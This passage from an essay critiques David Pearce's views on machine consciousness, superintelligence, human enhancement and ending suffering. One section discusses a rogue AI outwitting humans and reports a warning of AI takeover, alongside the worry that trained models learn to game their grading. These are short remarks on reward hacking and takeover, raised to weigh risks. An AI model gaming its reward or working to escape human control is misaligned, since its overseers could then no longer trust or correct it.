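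The dispute has continued with little reference to quantum physics. In *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2025) use neuroscientific theories of consciousness to derive features that a conscious system should have, and propose checking AI systems for them. This method makes sense only if the right computations might be enough for consciousness. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive and on how living bodies regulate and maintain themselves. His conclusion that today's kind of AI is unlikely to be conscious is close to Pearce's, but his argument does not rely on superpositions of neurons.

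### From having a mind to having an ability

Even if Pearce is right that computers have no minds, they might still do everything that minds do. To rule this out, he must also claim that binding performs tasks that no classical machine can perform fast enough.

Pearce argues that an animal must run an almost real-time model of its surroundings to act intelligently, and that binding makes this possible. A classical supercomputer attempting the same task would be "grinding away until Doomsday". He cites people with brain damage who are badly disabled because they cannot see motion, or can see only one object at a time. He adds that understanding other people requires first modelling the world they live in, so a machine without binding would fail at that too.

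The medical cases don't settle the matter, because these patients lose some of their experience and some of their brain's information processing together, and either loss could cause their difficulties. In 2026 Pearce gave an example that separates the two. He wrote that binding helps a healthy person beat someone with such a condition at chess, but that the chess program Stockfish, which he regards as a zombie, beats everyone.

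Pearce also compares modelling the world on a classical computer to factoring 1,500-digit numbers on one. This argument is no stronger, because he doesn't show that modelling a street is hard in the way factoring is. Factoring is a well-defined problem for which mathematicians know a fast quantum method but no fast classical one. Pearce also accepts the Church–Turing thesis, which he takes to mean that a computer with unlimited time and memory could simulate any process that can be put in digital form. His objection is therefore about speed, which engineers can measure.

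Pearce argues that a machine without experience would have to predict people by solving the equations of physics for every atom in them, which would take longer than the age of the universe. But he also admits a simpler method, which is to predict people from their habits. Nobody needs a theory of mind to predict that Fred will walk to the bus stop again today. Language models have extended this method much further than Pearce suggests, by learning from an enormous amount of text in which people describe what they and others think and feel.

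### The chapter's claims against AI in 2026

AI's success in mathematics doesn't count against Pearce's argument, because he always expected computers to excel at formal intelligence. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. Driverless cars would be harder for him to explain, because they have to do exactly what he said classical computers were too slow to do.

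Classical computers evidently can model a busy street in real time, since Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, in which the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. They still handle some unusual situations badly. California barred them from freeways in November 2026 after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Driving is also only one task, and the cars have sensors that no animal has.

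Language models also do well on tests of perspective-taking. Street and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Achieve Adult Human Performance on Higher-Order Theory of Mind Tasks*, asked what one character thinks another believes, the kind of question Pearce uses to define social intelligence. GPT-4 did about as well as adults overall and better than them on the most deeply nested questions. Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans*, compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat them at recognising false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but had trouble recognising tactless remarks. Critics replied that small changes to such stories could make models fail, though the models that failed were older ones. Answering questions about a story is also easier than dealing with a person over several months.

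Pearce wrote that his argument about social intelligence was not "decisive" and that it is "probably safest to be agnostic" about whether robots will ever match humans at modelling the world and other minds. That caution fits the evidence better than the remark about Doomsday a few pages earlier.

In 2012 Pearce argued that digital computers could not gain insight into their own lack of consciousness. In 2026 he wrote that he had been "completely blindsided by the transformer revolution in AI", referring to the design behind today's language models. He now describes himself as "very cautious" about upper bounds on zombie intelligence, meaning intelligence without consciousness. He allows that future versions of Claude may develop a functional counterpart of introspection richer than the introspection of self-reflective humans, though without experiencing anything.

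Pearce has not changed his mind about consciousness. He thinks a roundworm with 302 neurons has a mind and a superintelligent program on a classical computer would not, though he doesn't know what future quantum computers might do. He also still names one task such programs can never perform, which is exploring new kinds of experience from the inside. This claim is much safer than the one about navigation because it follows almost automatically from the premise that the programs have no experience.

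### Whether humans could outwit a rogue AI

Because Pearce doubted machines' social intelligence, he predicted in the chapter that a classical AI that turned against people would be vulnerable to "the low cunning of Machiavellian apes", meaning humans, and later to their cleverer descendants. He still warned against complacency, since people could program unconscious machines to manipulate others.

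Pearce's 2020 essay defends the prediction with a parable in which humans discover that they are living in a computer simulation. To escape, they would have to work out what the simulators' world is like, understand the simulators better than the simulators understand themselves, and trick them into building human bodies there. Pearce cannot rule this out but finds it barely credible, and he thinks software that tried to defeat its makers would face similar obstacles. The comparison seems poor for current AI because the people in the parable know nothing about their makers, whereas companies train language models on human writing and connect them to email, code and the internet.

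By 2026 Pearce was calling most AI risks "moonshine", while saying that a few were too nasty to put in print. But in Toronto that November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *Sock puppets* (2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. A system could do that without being conscious. To be sure of outwitting it, humans would have to keep understanding it better than it could predict them, and Pearce himself recommends agnosticism in his chapter about how well machines will model human minds.

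## Ending suffering, and whether a superintelligence would be kind

### The threat from human nature

Pearce thinks people have more to fear from one another than from a rogue AI. He names "conserving human nature in its present guise" as the biggest underlying threat to sentient life. He argues that evolution made men hunters and warriors, and left everyone ready to harm anyone who isn't their identical twin. By his count, men killed over 100 million people in the twentieth century, and the world now spends well over a trillion dollars a year on weapons. Pearce's 2020 essay repeats the claim and adds that weapons using narrow AI may become the most dangerous that men have used against each other.

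Pearce's ranking of the dangers of war and runaway AI is hard to assess because he can draw on a long record of wars, but runaway AI has not happened yet. The two dangers also overlap, since governments that fear each other may build AI quickly and carelessly.

Pearce adds that idealists are more likely than misanthropes to wipe out humanity. He means negative utilitarians, who put reducing suffering above everything else and might use a bioweapon to end it by ending life. Pearce is a negative utilitarian himself, but he proposes removing the suffering instead. His warning is in tension with the remedies he considers, because they all work by making people more compassionate.

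### Drugs, hormones and time

The simplest remedy is a drug like MDMA (ecstasy), which releases serotonin, dopamine and the bonding hormone oxytocin. For a few hours, users feel love for the world and feel loved by it. MDMA may also damage the brain cells that release serotonin. Pearce sees no technical reason why chemists couldn't make a safe, long-lasting version, but he doubts that people would agree to drug one another from early childhood.

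Raising oxytocin directly has other drawbacks. People who had not had the treatment could easily exploit those it made more trusting. Oxytocin can also strengthen loyalty to one's own group and so increase hostility to outsiders. Pearce also worries that a society with less testosterone would make slower progress in mathematics and physics, an idea he takes from the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's disputed theory of the "extreme male" brain.

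Pearce expects that if brain scanners let people read each other's minds, most relationships would "collapse in acrimony", because so many private thoughts are unkind.

Pearce hopes eventually to give everyone a generalised form of mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else being touched. He writes that people with the condition are liable to feel pain as acutely as the victim when they see someone get cut. Giving everyone the generalised form would, he argues, make deliberate unfriendliness "in effect, biologically impossible".

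Pearce says the biggest problem with all these proposals is how long they would take. He expects most religious and traditionally minded people to refuse enhancement, leading to messy political compromises "for centuries to come", and wars may happen in the meantime. If human nature is the greatest danger, a cure that takes centuries does little about the weapons that already exist. It would also come far too late if dangerous AI arrives within years, as some expect.

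### What mirror-touch does for empathy

Mirror-touch synaesthesia seems to be an extreme form of an ordinary response. In *Mechanisms of self-other representations and vicarious experiences of touch in mirror-touch synesthesia*, Banissy and Ward (2013) explain that watching someone touch another person activates touch areas in most people's brains, but only a few people consciously feel anything.

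Estimates of how many people have mirror-touch synaesthesia depend on the test. The 2009 study Pearce cites, by Banissy and colleagues, found it in 1.6% of a sample of students, according to Baron-Cohen, Robson and colleagues (2016) in *Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia Is Not Associated with Heightened Empathy*. In *Vicarious experiences of touch (mirror touch) in a Chinese sample*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2022) showed people 14 short videos of someone touching a woman's face or hands. They found that 6.3% of 915 people at a British university and 13.1% of 298 at a Chinese one felt a touch during at least seven of the videos.

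Pearce's hope depends on whether people with mirror-touch synaesthesia are more empathic. Baron-Cohen and colleagues compared 46 people who reported mirror-touch with 46 people who had no synaesthesia and 36 who see letters or numbers in colour. On an empathy questionnaire scored out of 80, the mirror-touch group averaged 43 and the group without synaesthesia averaged 48, but the difference was not statistically significant. The mirror-touch group was no better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes or faces, and it scored significantly lower on social skills.

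Of the 135 people with mirror-touch whom the researchers considered, 41 (30%) said they had an autism diagnosis. The share is probably lower among people with mirror-touch in general, because the researchers recruited partly through an autism research website. The overlap still poses a problem for Pearce, who treats autism as an inability to read minds and mirror-touch as a hint of godlike mind-reading.

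Some evidence does suggest that mirror-touch may come with stronger feelings about other people. An earlier study of ten people with mirror-touch found ordinary overall empathy but higher scores for emotional reactivity, meaning how strongly people respond to others' feelings. Li and colleagues cite work from 2018 that linked a high score on the video test to emotional reactivity and to recognising facial expressions. But nobody has shown that mirror-touch makes people behave more kindly. In the Chinese sample, people with more mirror-touch also reported more anxiety, and an anxious person may deal with someone else's pain by looking away.

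*Visual perspective and body ownership modulate vicarious pain and touch*, a review of the field, describes two theories of what causes mirror-touch, which could both be true. One is that the brain's touch areas are overactive, and the other is that the brain has trouble separating self from other. If the second is right, a person with mirror-touch is partly mistaking someone else's experience for their own, which isn't the same as understanding it. Some of Baron-Cohen's participants even felt touches when they watched someone touch an object that has no point of view to share, such as a fan or a lamp.

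Mirror-touch also works through sight. It might stop a fistfight, but someone who launches a missile never sees the people it kills, and Pearce worries most about weapons of that kind. He proposes a generalised version, but it would have to cover these unseen victims, and no natural case suggests how that could work.

### From intelligence to kindness

Pearce also argues that a full-spectrum superintelligence would be kind because of what it knew:

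1. Experiences are facts. That someone is in agony is as much a part of the world as the mass of an electron.
2. A superintelligence cannot be ignorant of so basic a kind of fact.
3. Agony matters by its very nature, so anyone who thinks another person's agony doesn't matter has failed to represent it adequately.
4. Each person seems to be the centre of the world, but this is an illusion that evolution favoured. A superintelligence would see through it and weigh everyone's experiences impartially.
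5. Pain already contains the urge to stop it, as when someone pulls a hand out of a fire. A mind that grasped everyone's pain would act in the same way for all of them.

Pearce uses "represent" to mean having another person's pain as if it were one's own. This is stronger than knowing about the pain. A doctor can know that a patient is in agony, how bad it is and what the patient will do to escape it, all without feeling it. Such knowledge doesn't ensure kindness, since a torturer uses it too. Feeling the pain as one's own would move almost anyone, but it isn't clear that intelligence requires it. A superintelligence might also sample each kind of pain once, remember it and carry on, just as most people have had toothache but don't spend their lives relieving it in others.

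Pearce wrote in 2026 that anyone who understood suicidal despair in more than a detached way would go insane. He added that he doesn't really understand what he is writing about, and wondered what mixture of knowledge and ignorance would make him most productive. This counts against his argument, because it suggests that a mind may need some distance from suffering to do anything about it.

The move to impartiality has a different weakness. Pearce and Yudkowsky argued about it on LessWrong in 2013, in the comments on *Decision Theory FAQ* by Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88. Their example was Jane, who wants burgers and doesn't care about the cow. Pearce said that Jane misjudges the world by privileging her own perspective. Yudkowsky replied that she has no false beliefs about being special; she predicts the world accurately and does whatever gets her the most burgers. Similarly, an AI that wanted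 only paperclips could know exactly why people find their own suffering so compelling without being moved by it, because its goals don't involve suffering.

Pearce answered that he could not see how two minds with perfect knowledge of each other's experiences could still disagree. He compared it to a fistfight between two people with mirror-touch synaesthesia. Another commenter imagined a devil that had lived through a cow's slaughter virtually, understood it better than any cow, and gave it no weight. Pearce thought such a being impossible, but he had no argument for this that didn't assume that full understanding brings concern.

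One commenter said he had enjoyed burning ants. Pearce replied that the man's pleasure had distorted his idea of what the ants felt, so that he was misrepresenting their panic as fun. On this account, cruelty is a kind of factual error. But the commenter had said he knew the ants were suffering and enjoyed it partly for that reason, so he was not mistaken about what they felt.

Pearce can always answer that such a person lacks full-spectrum intelligence. He writes that "Full-spectrum intelligence is friendly intelligence", and suggests that one criterion of full-spectrum superintelligence might be spreading extremely valuable experiences across the cosmos. If kindness is part of the definition, the conclusion is true by definition, but we can't use it to predict what gene-edited people will be like. A cruel genius with edited genes would be just as dangerous despite not meeting the definition.

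### The orthogonality thesis

Yudkowsky's position in that exchange is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. In his 2020 essay, Pearce traces this view to the belief that value judgements are neither true nor false, which would make the choice of ultimate goals arbitrary. But someone can accept the thesis and still believe in moral facts. A superintelligence might know that causing agony is wrong and not care, just as people sometimes do what they believe to be wrong.

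In 2020 Pearce answered that "Agony that doesn't inherently matter isn't agony". He added that a system unable to tell what matters isn't superintelligent, and is at most a savant, a tool or malware. This defends how he uses the word "superintelligence", but it doesn't make such a system any less dangerous.

Pearce and Yudkowsky disagree less about present-day machines than they seem to. Pearce grants that an unconscious optimiser "can't know or care" what it does to sentient beings, and that someone could program it to fill the world with bliss or with misery. He also thinks that digital computers feel nothing, so on his view the orthogonality thesis should hold for every AI that runs on one. His reason for doubting that such systems could wipe out humanity is that they are ignorant of experience, not that they would be kind.

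Pearce also accepts that kind behaviour doesn't require feelings. In HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), he writes that engineers with a sound theory of consciousness could build unfeeling but extremely intelligent machines that reliably detect sentient beings and treat them well. If so, AI safety is an engineering problem that people could work on without waiting for a biointelligence explosion.

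### Whom the kindness would protect

Pearce doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want humans, whom he calls "omnivorous killer apes", to continue in their present form. He compares "human-friendly" superintelligence to "Aryan-friendly" superintelligence. A benevolent superintelligence might rearrange a person's matter into "a blissful smart angel". Pearce says it could not wantonly hurt anyone, but many people would regard being rearranged as being killed.

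Weighing experiences impartially might not protect humans either. In the 2013 exchange, Pearce accepted that if a shortage of paperclips caused a superintelligence more anguish than humans can feel, its anguish would take precedence over human despair. The same reasoning would favour posthumans whose feelings were much stronger than ours.

David Roden's chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses* gives a more general reason for doubt. It defines posthumans as beings that have broken away from human society, whether they began as people or as machines, and argues that we may be unable to know what they are like until they exist. Pearce agrees that posthuman experience will be incomprehensible to us, and says of superintelligence that "we simply don't know". It is hard to see, then, how he can be so confident that it would be kind.

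A forum post, *The biological intelligence explosion*, argues that enhanced humans would pose their own alignment problem, the problem of getting a powerful mind to share other people's goals. This may be easier than aligning AI, because people at least understand human values. But it is harder in one way, because developers can try to shape an AI's goals from the start, whereas enhanced people would begin with goals that nobody had designed. Regulators could oversee the enhancements, though the post calls this a cruder tool. Pearce's own example starts with an edit for learning, so his biohacker would become more capable before becoming any kinder.

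### Raising the hedonic set-point

Pearce wants to end suffering by editing the genes that determine people's hedonic set-points, a plan that doesn't require a superintelligence to be kind. He argues that better circumstances alone won't make people lastingly happier, because they drift back to their set-points. He compares the set-point to a thermostat, which can be set high or low.

He would keep the ups and downs. If human feelings now run from −10 to +10, he imagines descendants whose feelings run from +70 to +100. Someone who touched a hot stove might fall from 95 to 72 and pull their hand away, because the drop would do the job that pain does now. Pearce calls these differences "gradients of bliss". They separate his plan from several others that people often confuse with it:

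- **Uniform bliss** would keep everyone at the same high level. Pearce rejects it because people whose feelings never changed would have nothing to guide their actions.
- **Wireheading** means stimulating the brain's reward centres directly. Pearce expects it to remain rare, because people absorbed in it would not raise children.
- **Utilitronium** is hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Pearce thinks classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, seem committed to converting everything into it, which would end intelligent life.

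Pearce argues that raising set-points is compatible with most moral theories and lets people keep their tastes, so someone who prefers Mozart to Morrissey could still do so. But in 2025 he wrote that gradients of bliss may be "only a transitional era", after which engineers could bring experience "arbitrarily close to pure hedonium", another name for utilitronium. In that case, his plan might only delay the outcome he contrasts it with.

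It is also uncertain whether a small drop in bliss would make people react quickly enough. At 72, the person at the stove would still feel better than anyone alive today, and might not hurry. Pearce compares this to sex, which has peaks and dips but is pleasant throughout. The comparison shows that pleasure can guide behaviour, but not that it can protect people from burns.

Pearce's plan also covers wild animals. He would use gene drives, which spread an edited gene through a wild population, to raise animals' set-points and turn predators into plant-eaters. Without predators, the number of herbivores would grow rapidly and many would starve, so he would add birth control for wild animals and have AI monitor every cubic metre of the planet. He recommends trying this first in enclosed habitats.

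### Jo Cameron and the list of genes

The best evidence that a person can live well with very little suffering is Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher. Doctors became curious when she needed almost no painkillers after hand surgery in her sixties. In 2019 researchers reported that she had a common genetic variant that weakens FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, the body's own cannabis-like molecule. She was also missing a stretch of DNA in a neighbouring gene, now called FAAH-OUT, that helps keep FAAH active. She had raised levels of anandamide and related molecules, and scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression.

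Cameron's case supports the claim that genes can permit a cheerful life, and Pearce suspects that others like her have gone unnoticed because they assume their mood is normal. Her case is weaker evidence for gradients of bliss, because she seems to lack part of the warning signal and to have no milder one in its place. She has often burned herself without noticing until she smelled her own flesh. She also reports being forgetful. She is only one person, and her cheerfulness may have other causes. Copying the effect with drugs has proved difficult. In a trial published in 2012, a Pfizer drug that almost completely blocked FAAH did not relieve arthritis pain in the knee.

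In 2026 Pearce wrote that modifying "a dozen or so genes" could make unpleasant experience trivial. His list included FAAH, FAAH-OUT, SCN9A (the pain gene from his 2012 example), the oxytocin receptor gene OXTR, and several genes involved in mood and stress, such as SLC6A4, BDNF and COMT. He acknowledged "huge challenges". Mood depends on many genes, each gene affects more than one trait, and the effects vary with a person's development and surroundings.

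These concessions may mean that editing so few genes won't work. Psychiatrists once thought that SLC6A4, BDNF and COMT had sizeable effects on depression. In 2019, Border and colleagues tested 18 such genes in data from several hundred thousand people and found that, as a group, they were no more closely linked to depression than other genes. Editing these genes might still have effects that natural variants don't, but there is little reason to expect it to abolish low mood.

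Pearce once expected ending suffering to take hundreds of years, but he now thinks AI might make it technically possible within decades by designing the right combinations of genes. He sees politics as the main obstacle.

### Whether permanent happiness would still be happiness

Nourbakhsh objects that if everyone were permanently and profoundly happy, happiness would disappear and become "the drudgery that is a fact of life". Pearce answered the same complaint in 2025, after a German television interview. He said that people with severe chronic depression may never feel joy, but their suffering is no less real, and that people who are happy by temperament do appreciate their happiness. This seems to answer the claim that happiness needs misery for contrast. Pearce's plan would also keep some moments better than others, so the objection works better against uniform bliss than against his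 proposal.

Nourbakhsh remarks in passing that people could program themselves to be happy even if their other edits had turned out "mediocre and buggy". Pearce's loop depends on biohackers noticing when an edit has gone wrong, and someone who feels wonderful whatever happens may be slow to notice, or may not mind. Pearce answers such worries by arguing that a higher set-point need not dull critical judgement. That may be true of naturally cheerful people, but nobody has tested it at the levels of happiness he has in mind.

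Ending suffering would also create a problem for Pearce's argument about kindness. He says that only a mind that has never known agony could doubt that agony matters, yet he wants to build minds that cannot feel it. In 2025 he listed as a possibility that posthumans would have no conception of unpleasant experience. By his own standard, such minds could not adequately represent the suffering of creatures that still suffered, such as a human who had refused the edits or an animal on another planet. They might still help out of habit or principle, but they would be relying on second-hand knowledge, which he thinks is not enough to make a mind kind.
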